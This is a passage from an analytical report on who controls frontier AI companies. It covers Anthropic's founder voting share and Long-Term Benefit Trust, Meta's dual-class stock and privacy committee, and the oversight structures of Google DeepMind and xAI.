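Suppose a group of pension funds proposes that Anthropic publish a list of the model releases its directors have reviewed. For simplicity, assume there are 1,000 votes and all are cast. The Class F share carries 501 of them and the Class A shares carry 499.

| Situation | Class A votes in favour | Class F votes in favour | Total in favour | Result |
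| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every Class A share in favour, Class F against | 499 | 0 | 499 | Fails |
| 80% of Class A in favour, Class F against | 399 | 0 | 399 | Fails |
| 10% of Class A in favour, Class F in favour | 50 | 501 | 551 | Passes |
| 80% of Class A in favour, founders unable to agree | 399 | 401 | 800 | Passes |

The first result is the one that matters to investors. Anthropic warns them in the filing that Class A holders generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". A proposal of this kind would usually only advise the board, so the pension funds might still gain something from a vote of 399 to 601. It would show that most outside shareholders wanted the list, and directors embarrassed by such a vote sometimes give way.

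The founders' voting majority also protects Anthropic from a takeover. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the vote and couldn't force through a merger. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis said Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run the company. The directors of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic can refuse such an offer on public grounds, and Anthropic's founders can refuse it for any reason.

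### A board election

The trust alone elects four directors, using its single Class T share. The other three seats each go to a general vote, in which the founders have 501 votes and the other shareholders have 499. If the founders vote together, they can fill all three seats even if every other shareholder opposes their candidates.

Outside investors lost their dedicated board seat when Anthropic listed. Anthropic had created the seat in 2023 so that its newer investors would be "directly represented on the board into the future", and Razavi held it until the listing. The founders may well keep electing someone investors like, but investors can no longer require them to.

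The founders' 50.1% of shareholder votes has no direct effect on board decisions, because each director has one vote. If all seven seats are filled, the trust's four directors can outvote the founders' three. They can dismiss Dario Amodei, refuse to approve a budget or require more testing before a release. The founders can't reverse these decisions through an ordinary shareholder vote, because shareholders don't give managers orders. On paper, the trust has the stronger position on the decisions that matter most for safety, provided its four directors vote together. If one sides with the founders, the trust's side loses four to three.

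### When founders disagree or leave

A company owned by the co-founders holds the Class F share, so no founder can vote it alone. The company's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If most of the remaining founders can't agree on how to vote, the share generally follows the split among Class A shares, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders (see the last row of the table above).

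As founders leave, the number of members who have to agree falls from four of seven to three of five and then to two of three, at which point two people could cast 50.1% of the votes. Those two could be the Amodeis, who are siblings. The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining. This limit prevents one person from inheriting those votes, which is an improvement on many founder-controlled companies, but a minimum of four or five founders would also have prevented control by a pair.

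After that, Class A shareholders would decide general matters with one vote per share. The board would be divided into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Shareholders could replace only about a third of the elected board each year. American companies once used this arrangement to slow hostile bidders, but most large ones have dropped it because it makes directors less responsive. At Anthropic it would mainly be a backup defence against a takeover, since a bidder who won all three general seats would still face the trust's four directors.

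The trust's own share has no expiry date. Under the charter that loops examined, converting Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the Class T stock goes to someone not bound by the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", but those provisions are the weak balancing duty described earlier and would be poor protection on their own.

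If the Class T stock disappeared while the founders still held Class F, the general vote would presumably cover all seven seats, and the founders would decide who fills them. They would therefore gain the most from the end of the trust.

### Who can overrule the trust

Stockholders have always had some power to change the trust. In 2023 Anthropic said it expected most changes to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained more seats. Anthropic argued that it is "rare to get something like this right on the first try", and that a design mistake that couldn't be changed could be dangerous too.

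*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If stockholders could change the trust whenever it got in their way, it had power only over matters they didn't care about much. How serious this problem is depends on the size of the majority needed to change the trust and on who counts towards it.

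Reports before the October filing put the threshold at 85% of shareholders. If that meant 85% of all general votes, including those of the Class F share, the founders would supply 50.1 percentage points and need another 34.9 from Class A. That is about 70% of the Class A votes, so they would have to persuade many pension funds and index funds. If it meant 85% of the shares by ownership, the founders' 10% would leave them 75 points short, and holders of more than 15% could together preserve the trust.

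Mowshowitz reads the filing differently. He concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which would make the consent of outside shareholders unnecessary. His summary gives no percentages for either group, so it doesn't establish how large a majority of the staff the founders would need. A rule requiring the consent of 85% of shareholders would protect the trust as long as a fair number of outsiders valued it, but on his reading, the people the trust is supposed to oversee could remove that oversight if they agreed with one another.

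Employees probably hold their share of the vote through Class E stock, which has no economic value. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Rijo reports that an employee who joins a rival loses the stock. This rule keeps competitors' staff from voting on Anthropic's future, but it also removes the votes of safety researchers who resign in protest and join another laboratory.

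In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back by threatening to leave. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei against the other founders' wishes, and Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could help overrule the trust by voting, without anyone having to threaten to destroy the company. A vote would be more orderly and would let staff who disagreed with the founders say so, perhaps in secret. But the trust could then win a public fight with the founders only if enough employees supported it, much as OpenAI's directors needed staff support in practice, though no rule required it.

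Anthropic defends founder control by arguing that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that the structure should "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". The founders chose to set up the trust when they could have kept full control, and it's reasonable to think they would protect the mission better than most shareholders would. But the trust is most useful when the founders have changed their minds or are wrong, which is also when they would want to use their power to overrule it.

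### Committees and the November listing

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the committee that nominates directors and oversees corporate governance. Most listed companies must fill this committee with independent directors, but Anthropic has used its exemption as a controlled company to appoint her. This changes little for the three general seats, because the founders would decide who fills them anyway. It would matter more if the committee also suggested candidates to the trust, because she would then help find the people meant to supervise her.

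The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appointed both, and neither is a manager at Anthropic. Daniela Amodei said that Narasimhan had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Someone who has taken drugs through clinical trials knows what it is like to hold back a valuable product because the evidence isn't good enough. But neither member is an AI researcher, whereas a computer scientist chairs OpenAI's equivalent committee. Two members is also very few for a company of this size, and one resignation would leave only one.

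Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading on Nasdaq was due to start the next day. The offering was 980 million Class A shares, about 956 million from the company and 24 million from existing holders, and the banks had an option to buy 147 million more (Anthropic (2026)). Not counting that option, Anthropic would raise about $79.4 billion before fees.

The buyers of those 980 million shares got just under 6% of the company and almost no influence over it, but they can still sell. A falling share price would make employees poorer and new capital more expensive, and both would put pressure on directors. That pressure is probably weaker than at OpenAI in 2023, because Anthropic already had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and the offering raised at least $79 billion more. But Anthropic has promised to spend several times that on computing power, so it may well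 have to raise money from investors again.

### Who decides on a release

In the filing, Anthropic denies the trust and its trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. To stop a model that management wanted to release, the trustees would have to go through the directors:

1. The trustees learn of the planned release, and of the risk, early enough to act.
2. They persuade the directors they elected to intervene, or replace those who won't.
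3. At least four of the seven directors vote to hold the model back.
4. The chief executive complies, or the same majority dismisses him.

This could take weeks, but a company may decide on a release in days. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release itself. There does not appear to be a public case in which Anthropic's trust delayed or changed a release. The trustees may have influenced decisions privately, since part of their role is to advise the board and management, but outsiders cannot tell whether they have.

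The first step is the one most likely to fail. The charter entitles the trust to advance notice of certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary product launch fits neither example. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its internal policy on severe risks, came closer to covering a launch. It required the chief executive and a designated officer to decide whether a model's safeguards were good enough and to share that decision with the board and the trust before going ahead, but the trustees didn't have to approve it.

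Anthropic created the trust for extreme events and long-range questions, such as whether leaders had an incentive to test for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to be first to market. It never meant the trust to review each launch, and in 2023 it wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. This is a sensible division of work for five part-time outsiders, but it leaves a gap. An ordinary launch of a frontier model can turn out to be an extreme event, and the trustees may find out only afterwards. A written rule giving the safety and risk committee the power to halt a release would fill most of that gap without involving the trustees, but Anthropic does not appear to have published one.

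### The trustees' expertise and independence

Anthropic's filing describes the trust as a body with expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". The four trustees in October fit three of those fields well, but none was a career AI safety researcher like Christiano, who was a trustee when the trust began. The three directors appointed by the trust come from entertainment, government and medicine, so neither the trustees nor these directors could easily challenge Anthropic's researchers on a technical claim. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

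This choice has some merit, because the trustees' main job is to pick directors and judge their performance, which takes good judgement about people and the nerve to dismiss somebody powerful. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and Fontaine knows national security. A technical specialist might also have close friends at the company, since the field is small. But a trust with five seats and one vacancy has room for at least one person who can read a safety evaluation and notice what is missing. The empty board seat was another chance to appoint someone with that skill.

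Another complaint was that outsiders couldn't read the trust's rules. On 7 October loops asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that might bind the trust in its choice of directors, and guessed that the listing would make them public. According to Rijo, the 26 October filing included the trust and founder agreements as exhibits, which largely answers the complaint, though three years late. Rijo's list of exhibits doesn't mention a voting agreement by name, but such agreements commonly end when a company lists, so it may no longer matter.

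The public can also learn a little more about the trustees' views from Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with commentary from the trust. The company says it will publish the report every year. Elsewhere in it, the company grades itself against five aims, including that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved" and that everyone shares in AI's benefits. Experts told ABC News that the structure gives Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure its own benefit to society, and such broad aims do leave a lot of room. Commentary from trustees, who hold no shares, partly remedies this if they are willing to criticise the company in its own report.

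### Whether the mission would hold when it is costly

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She expects that to happen through competition, for example from open Chinese models with fewer restrictions. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic has already told investors that it will not slow frontier development on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that helps to improve AI. A board majority that wanted to stop development while rivals continued would be legally free to do so, but it would need strong evidence and a lot of confidence, because it would be contradicting what the company had told people who had just bought its shares.

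The legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, whose lessons from OpenAI's crisis appear above, discussed the filing with Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas. The central question in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) is what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Tallarita's test in 2023 was whether a company limits the power of both investors and executives.

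Anthropic's structure tightly limits the power of outside investors and business partners, but limits executives less. Public investors can't elect a director, pass a proposal or sell the company to a bidder against the founders' wishes, and the largest business partners have almost no votes. Two of the seven founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the chief executive and the president, and the company gave all seven more voting power in the same year that the trust finally gained its board majority. The trust can still dismiss either Amodei through the board, which nobody at a typical founder-controlled company could do. Whether the dismissal lasted would depend on how many other founders and employees agreed with it.

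## Meta: one founder in control of products with billions of users

An average of 3.58 billion people a day used Meta's apps in December 2025. The company has no trust or foundation above its board and is not a public benefit corporation. Mark Zuckerberg, who founded it as Facebook in 2004, is its chief executive, chairs its board and casts about 61% of the shareholder votes. The directors can legally overrule him on any of Meta's products, including the AI in them, but he has enough votes to replace them.

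### Ten votes a share

The public buys Meta's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten votes and turn into Class A shares if their owner sells them. On 1 April 2026 Zuckerberg controlled 99.8% of the Class B shares, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting. The share counts in it give these totals:

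| | Shares | Votes | Part of the company | Part of the vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zuckerberg | 342.5 million | 3,419 million | 13.5% | 60.8% |
| Everyone else | 2,196 million | 2,201 million | 86.5% | 39.2% |

The fund manager BlackRock owned about 6% of the company and had 2.8% of the votes.

A founder whose shares carry ten votes each can outvote holders of one-vote shares with slightly more than one eleventh (9.1%) of the company, because each of the founder's shares offsets ten of theirs. Zuckerberg could therefore have sold nearly a third of his stake in April and kept his majority. His voting power has grown from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in October 2026. *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026) attributes this partly to share buybacks. When Meta buys back Class A shares, it removes other people's votes.

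As a controlled company, Meta is not required to have a majority of independent directors, but it classes eleven of its twelve directors as independent. Some have ties to Meta or its founder that the board judged harmless. For example, Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm had a stake in a start-up that Meta bought in 2025, and Peggy Alford was chief financial officer of Zuckerberg's philanthropic organisation until 2019. All twelve directors serve one-year terms. If the Class B shares lose their majority of the vote, the board will switch to staggered three-year terms, the same defence that Anthropic keeps in reserve.

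### What the other shareholders voted for

At the annual meeting in May 2026, a pension plan run by NorthStar Asset Management asked Meta to move to one vote per share, preferably within seven years. The proposal got 26.5% of the vote. *Meta AGM Results*, in the newsletter corpgov, subtracted Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes from the total against and found that 85.2% of the remaining votes were in favour. These percentages imply roughly 1.3 billion votes for the proposal and 3.6 billion against, with only about 230 million of the votes against coming from other shareholders.

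| Item | Votes in favour | In favour without Zuckerberg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per share | 26.5% | 85.2% |
| A yearly vote on executives' pay | 27.1% | 87.3% |
| Publish results by share class | 20.1% | 64.7% |
| Report on oversight of data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
| Report on tying executives' pay to child safety | 3.4% | 11.1% |
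| Elect John Elkann as a director | 82.7% | 44.6% |

The last column assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his shares as the board recommended. Outsiders can't check this because Meta doesn't publish results by share class. The Illinois State Treasurer (2026) urged shareholders to vote for a proposal that would have required Meta to publish them. The British pension investor Railpen also backed the proposal, arguing that investors can't otherwise tell what independent shareholders think. Meta's board replied that its existing disclosures were enough.

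Most outside shareholders wanted more power over Meta, but they did not want to use it on AI or child safety. About two thirds of their votes opposed the report on AI data, and nearly four fifths opposed the assessment of chatbots. Equal voting rights would have ended Zuckerberg's control, but neither proposal would have passed. Some investors may have agreed with the board that the reports would add little to what Meta already publishes. Still, these results give little support to critics who hope that shareholder democracy will make AI safer.

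### A class of shares with no votes

On 20 October 2026, seven companies through which Zuckerberg holds shares approved a new class of Meta stock by written consent. They held 56.1% of the votes, so Meta did not need votes from anyone else. In its *Information Statement* (2026), Meta told the other shareholders that it would not hold a meeting and did not want their proxies. Under the plan, each shareholder receives one non-voting Class C share for every share they own.

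Meta says it will use Class C shares to raise capital, pay employees and buy companies without diluting anyone's vote. It expected to invest $135 billion to $140 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, and in the third quarter it spent $2.1 billion more cash than it brought in. But Gerut's article reports that Meta could have raised about $700 billion by selling ordinary stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority, so the need for capital doesn't explain why the new shares should carry no votes. Zuckerberg had personal reasons to want shares he could sell without losing control, including his charitable pledges and a proposed California wealth tax.

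Three independent directors, Robert Kimmitt, Charlie Songhurst and Tony Xu, negotiated the terms with Zuckerberg. In August he asked for 20 Class C shares for each existing share, along with a pay package. This would in principle have let him sell all his Class C stock and keep 60.8% of the votes while owning about 0.6% of the company. The directors called the request "excessive" and at one point discussed resigning.

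They settled on one new share for each existing one. Zuckerberg can sell a fifth of his Class C shares freely, but can sell the rest only if he also sells or converts an equal number of voting shares. Based on April's share counts, selling the free fifth would reduce his stake from 13.5% to about 12.1% without reducing his votes. The directors therefore obtained significant concessions from someone who could have replaced them, although Meta may issue more Class C shares later if its stock reaches what the company calls "extraordinary stock price targets".

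Two union benefit funds and two individual investors sued a week after the consent. They claim that Zuckerberg "bullied" the three directors by threatening to leave California and to block any new voting shares (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*). They also argue that the directors lacked independence. Xu had disclosed a personal friendship with Zuckerberg but said it would not affect his judgement.

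Meta is holding back the Class C shares while the litigation continues, with a trial due in April 2027 (Dobler 2026, *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus*). In a similar case, Delaware's Court of Chancery blocked a restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, but let the company seek an immediate appeal (Law360, *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court*). Zuckerberg's votes were enough to approve Meta's plan, but that approval doesn't establish that he treated the other shareholders fairly.

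### The privacy committee

The federal government has also tried to limit Zuckerberg's control. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of breaking a 2012 privacy order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order from the FTC, which required the board to have an independent privacy committee. The FTC said this would end Zuckerberg's "unfettered control" over decisions affecting users' privacy.

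An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, who must meet the order's standards for independence and for experience in privacy and compliance. The FTC announced that only a supermajority of the board could dismiss a member. According to Meta, only the nominating committee can recommend removing a member, so Zuckerberg cannot get one removed just by asking the board.

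The members' seats on the main board seem less secure. Members stand for election to the board every year, and any who lose must also leave the committee. The nominating committee decides whom the board may nominate, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to determine the result. Alford, who chairs the nominating committee, joined the privacy committee in May 2026, so she now leads the group that recommends whether she and her colleagues keep their places.

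In June 2025 Meta merged its privacy and audit committees. Three directors now oversee the accounts, taxes, internal audit, the privacy programme, cybersecurity, generative AI and the well-being of young users, at a company with $201 billion of revenue in 2025. The two committees met a total of nine times in 2025 before the merger, and the combined committee met five times that year afterwards. Combining the work could help directors see how a product risk becomes a financial one, but it leaves less time for each subject.

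The committee's achievements are hard to judge because its discussions are private. An outside assessor reviews the privacy programme every two years, which gives the members a source of information besides management. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the order, and said the assessor had found gaps in the programme. Meta disputed the accusation. The assessor's findings suggest that outside review can uncover problems, but they don't show whether the committee had pressed managers to fix them. There is no public example of the committee stopping a product, and Meta does not describe it as having the power to halt AI releases, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does.

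### The lawsuit over Cambridge Analytica

The FTC had opened its investigation in March 2018, after news that the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on about 87 million Facebook users without proper authorisation (PPC Land's *Meta settles shareholder lawsuit for 190 million over privacy failures*). Shareholders filed a derivative suit the same year. They accused directors of repeatedly failing to stop privacy violations, and later of agreeing to the $5 billion settlement in order to shield Zuckerberg from personal liability, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). They wanted Zuckerberg and the other defendants to reimburse Meta about $8 billion for its fines and legal costs.

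The trial began in Delaware on 16 July 2025. It was the first trial of claims that directors had breached their oversight duty under the standard Delaware set in 1996 (Bloomberg Law, *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval*, 2026). One witness said the directors had considered Zuckerberg essential to the business and had seen no sign that he was personally involved in the privacy failures. The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg, the former chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg or Andreessen had to appear.

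Under the settlement, the directors' liability insurers pay Meta $190 million, about 2.4% of the $8 billion and roughly eight hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of that in fees, which would leave Meta at least $133 million (Board Stewardship's *Mark Zuckerberg & Former Meta Directors Reach USD 190 Million Privacy Deal*). Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring, make it harder to retaliate against employees who report privacy problems, and adopt a code of conduct on directors' conflicts of interest (Insurance Journal, 2025). The court approved the deal in April 2026.

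Both sides had reasons to settle, so the small sum doesn't prove that the claims were weak or that the directors escaped lightly. The shareholders had to meet a difficult legal standard and could have ended up with nothing, while the defendants avoided public questioning and the possibility of a huge judgment. Shareholders could sue without Zuckerberg's consent, which made the case one of the few checks on Meta that his votes could not block. But it took seven years to reach trial, and the settlement did not change the voting structure. The protection for employees may prove to be the settlement's most useful term, because independent directors need to hear warnings before they can respond to them.

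### The Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board is a panel of lawyers, journalists, academics and former public officials who review Meta's decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is not a board of directors and has no authority over the company's management. Users can appeal to it after exhausting Meta's own appeals process, and Meta can also refer cases.

Meta funds the panel through a separate trust, to which it committed $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The trust keeps managers from stopping a payment because they dislike a ruling, but the panel still depends on Meta to renew its funding eventually. Anthropic's trust is similarly separate from management, but it can elect directors.

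Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on whether a particular post stays up or comes down, unless doing so would break the law. The panel can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must respond to publicly but can reject. In January 2025 Meta loosened its content rules and ended its American fact-checking programme without the panel's agreement. The panel had no power to suspend these changes, but that April it said Meta had announced them "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure".

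The panel handles AI mainly when somebody posts AI-generated content. For example, it has ruled on fake sexual images of public figures and pressed Meta to label manipulated media more clearly. Its authority comes from rules written for posts and accounts, so it cannot block a model's release, choose its training data or change how Meta's assistant answers users in private chats. A harmful answer in a private chat may also leave no public post to appeal. Even if Meta extended the panel's remit to chatbots, the panel would need the power to examine the model itself, because reviewing individual answers would work poorly when a small fault could produce millions of similar ones.

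### The case for founder control

Meta's board defends the two share classes by saying they let it "focus on the long term". According to NorthStar's proposal, Meta's market value fell by $214 billion in October 2025 because investors were alarmed by its spending on AI. NorthStar treats this as evidence of bad governance. A defender of Zuckerberg could use the same event to argue that a chief executive who feared dismissal would have cut the spending after one bad week, before anyone knew whether it would pay off. Meta also spent about $21 billion, or 18% of its costs, on its virtual reality and smart glasses business in 2025. Few chief executives of companies with one vote per share could spend that much for years on an uncertain product.

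Zuckerberg's independence from investors could also help safety. If he decided to delay a model for a year, they could sell their shares but could not replace him with someone who would release it sooner. OpenAI's directors had no such protection in 2023 from the people they depended on. But the same independence would protect a founder who wanted to release a model too early, and Meta gives no outside group the power to judge whether a release is premature and intervene.

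Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, compiles the best-known American data on new dual-class companies. Lichtenberg reports from these data that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. So did 41% of all companies that went public that year, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies that have listed since 1980, those with dual-class stock beat similar stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

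These returns count against the claim that unequal votes make a bad investment, but they are weaker evidence that unequal votes cause good performance. Founders with the most promising companies have the most bargaining power, so they are probably the ones who can persuade investors to accept fewer votes. The returns also cover only three years, whereas Meta has been listed for fourteen. That is too short to test the main objection to founder control, which concerns what happens when the founder's skills or interests change.

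### An expiry date

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), the legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it goes public. They argue that this advantage tends to fade as the business changes and the founder ages, while the costs of the founder's control tend to rise. Founders often sell shares to diversify their wealth, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes.

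In August 2026, a federal judge approved Meta's $17.1 billion agreement with 29 states over harm to young users. The settlement shows how small the founder's share of a loss can be, since Zuckerberg, with a 13.5% stake, bore about $2.3 billion of it and the other shareholders bore about $14.8 billion. *A flawed system and one man's hubris cost Meta shareholders $17 billion* (Behar, 2026) blames Zuckerberg's control. The settlement alone cannot establish that, because companies with ordinary voting also harm customers and pay for it. The prospect of losing $2.3 billion is also a strong reason for anyone to be careful.

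Bebchuk and Kastiel also explain why founders rarely give up control voluntarily, even when doing so would make the company more valuable. A founder receives only a part of the gain, in proportion to his stake. Suppose equal voting rights would add $100 billion to Meta's value. Zuckerberg would receive about $13.5 billion of that, so he would refuse if control were worth more than that to him. If his stake fell to 5%, his part of the gain would fall to $5 billion, and he would refuse if control were worth more than that.

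Some critics propose that dual-class structures expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders without ties to the founder vote for an extension. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, recommends a seven-year phase-out. Founders could still offer investors a long-term plan, but they would have to persuade them again once investors could judge the results.

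A vote on a fixed date may come at a bad time. Meta listed in May 2012, so a ten-year limit would have expired in May 2022, when its shares had lost about half their value and investors were angry about spending on virtual reality. They might well have voted to end Zuckerberg's control, and the shares are now worth about three times as much as they were then. But part of the recovery followed cuts he made under pressure from those investors, so their complaints were not merely short-sighted. Allowing the vote at any time within a two-year window would reduce the effect of one bad quarter.

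Another option is to end the extra votes when the founder's ownership drops below a set level. With a floor of 10%, Zuckerberg could sell all his freely transferable Class C shares and keep control, but Meta could then issue only about 1.1 billion more Class C shares to other people before his ownership fell below the floor. This would limit the gap between votes and ownership directly, regardless of the share price on a particular date. Anthropic has no such floor for its founders, who would keep 50.1% of general votes almost no matter how much they gave away. Investors can ask for a floor or an expiry date before a company lists, while it is still seeking their money. Meta's shareholders would now need Zuckerberg's votes to adopt either one.

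## Google DeepMind and xAI: frontier AI inside a larger company

Google DeepMind and xAI each began as a separate company with its own board, and each is now part of a much larger company. Google DeepMind's leaders answer to Alphabet, whose directors also oversee search and advertising, and xAI's leaders answer to SpaceX, whose directors also oversee rockets, satellites and a social network. No rule requires either parent to choose a director for their knowledge of AI. A subsidiary can keep its own board, but a parent that owns all the shares can replace that board at any time.

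### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $400 million to $650 million. It agreed in the deal to set up an ethics board to oversee the technology, but never publicly named the board's members. DeepMind's safety board held one meeting at SpaceX, where the guests included Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, and Reid Hoffman, LinkedIn's co-founder. Sebastian Mallaby's history *The Infinity Machine*, in a passage reproduced in *Book review*, describes how both men listened to DeepMind's plans and then "used what they had heard to double-cross" its co-founder Demis Hassabis by helping to start OpenAI. That was Hassabis's view. Musk had his own grievance, since Google's co-founder Larry Page had told him it was "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Whoever was right, managers will not share much with overseers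 who might start a competing company.

DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that their proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. They reasoned that AI this powerful "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity", The Verge Today reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Google ended the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

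Google's refusal is understandable, since it had paid for the laboratory and was covering its large losses. Few owners would give up control of a business just as they hoped to make money from it. The founders were also in a weak position because they were still negotiating seven years after they had sold DeepMind, when about all they could threaten to do was leave. Ben & Jerry's, by contrast, got its independent board written into the sale agreement, with legal powers that the board could use against Unilever for two decades.

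### Who approves a Google DeepMind release

Employees do most of the oversight today. A Responsibility and Safety Council of senior staff reviews research and releases against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from more capable systems. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches a threshold for dangerous abilities, and an internal governance body must accept that case before the model's general release.

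This resembles OpenAI's process without the last step, in which managers must get past a Foundation board committee whose chair works elsewhere. Google DeepMind's framework does not appear to give Alphabet's directors a similar vote. If the council and Hassabis disagreed about a launch, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would be the natural person to settle it, but he is also responsible for the products waiting for the model. Employees know the models far better than part-time directors could and can start asking questions months before launch, but their careers depend on the people they may have to refuse.

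### Alphabet's founders and its new committee

Alphabet has three share classes, which carry one vote, ten votes and no votes per share. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin together hold a little over half the votes, so the arguments over dual-class stock at Meta apply here too. Unlike at Meta, however, neither founder has a majority alone, and neither is chief executive. This matters for AI because Alphabet's directors could dismiss Pichai, who does not control their election, although they would be unwise to do so if both founders objected.

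Alphabet shareholders brought a derivative suit against Pichai, Page, Brin and others over alleged monopolistic practices in advertising, search and the Google Play app store. In 2025 Alphabet settled by agreeing to create the board's newest oversight body, a committee that takes over risk and compliance from the audit committee, along with a committee of senior vice presidents reporting to Pichai (Insurance Journal). Alphabet must also preserve communications about compliance, according to Scott+Scott's *Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025). Judge Rita Lin entered final judgment that October, and her court can still enforce the terms (Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025)).

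Alphabet promised to spend $500 million on this over ten years. Lawyers described the money as funding to "completely revamp and rebuild" the company's compliance structure, according to The D&O Diary's *Alphabet Settles Antitrust-Related Derivative Suit for $500 Million* (2025). In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025), Judge Lin noted that the sum was a total, not an addition to existing plans, and asked what Alphabet would have spent without the settlement. Alphabet confirmed in *Defendants’ Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that $500 million was a minimum, but could not answer her question precisely because it did not track all its compliance spending centrally. At a hearing a week later, Lin said the figure had "looked pretty good" to her before she thought to ask about the history (transcript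 published by Alphabet, 2025).

The commitment works out to $50 million a year. Alphabet took in about $350 billion in 2024, or $50 million roughly every 75 minutes. It may well have been spending more than the minimum already.

Lin also raised a harder problem, which the shareholders' lawyers restate in *Response to June 18 Court Order* (2025). Their complaint alleged that directors had repeatedly heard warnings and ignored them because insiders controlled the board. The settlement mainly ensures that warnings reach the board, through the new committee and an internal Trust and Compliance Council. This helps if directors would act on the warnings, but much less if they already know about a problem and would rather not act. A separate committee with its own minutes can at best make their inaction harder to hide.

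None of the three main elements Lin listed at the hearing (the spending, the committee and the other compliance reforms) is specifically about AI. A committee for regulatory compliance would presumably deal with AI wherever a law does, for example if Google DeepMind broke California's AI safety law. A dangerous but legal model would fit its remit less naturally. Alphabet could extend the remit to cover such models, which would be much easier than starting from nothing because the committee already exists and has a budget.

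### xAI's changes of form

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a legal form that includes a public purpose. The company has changed its legal status or owner about once a year since then.

| Date | Change | Effect on oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | Musk incorporates xAI in Nevada as a benefit corporation | Must serve society and have an outsider assess it yearly |
| May 2024 | xAI drops that status | No stated public purpose and no yearly assessment |
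| 28 March 2025 | xAI buys the social network X | One private company, still under Musk |
| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX buys xAI | SpaceX's board becomes responsible for Grok |
| 12 June 2026 | SpaceX's shares begin trading | Public accounts, and an audit committee that covers AI |

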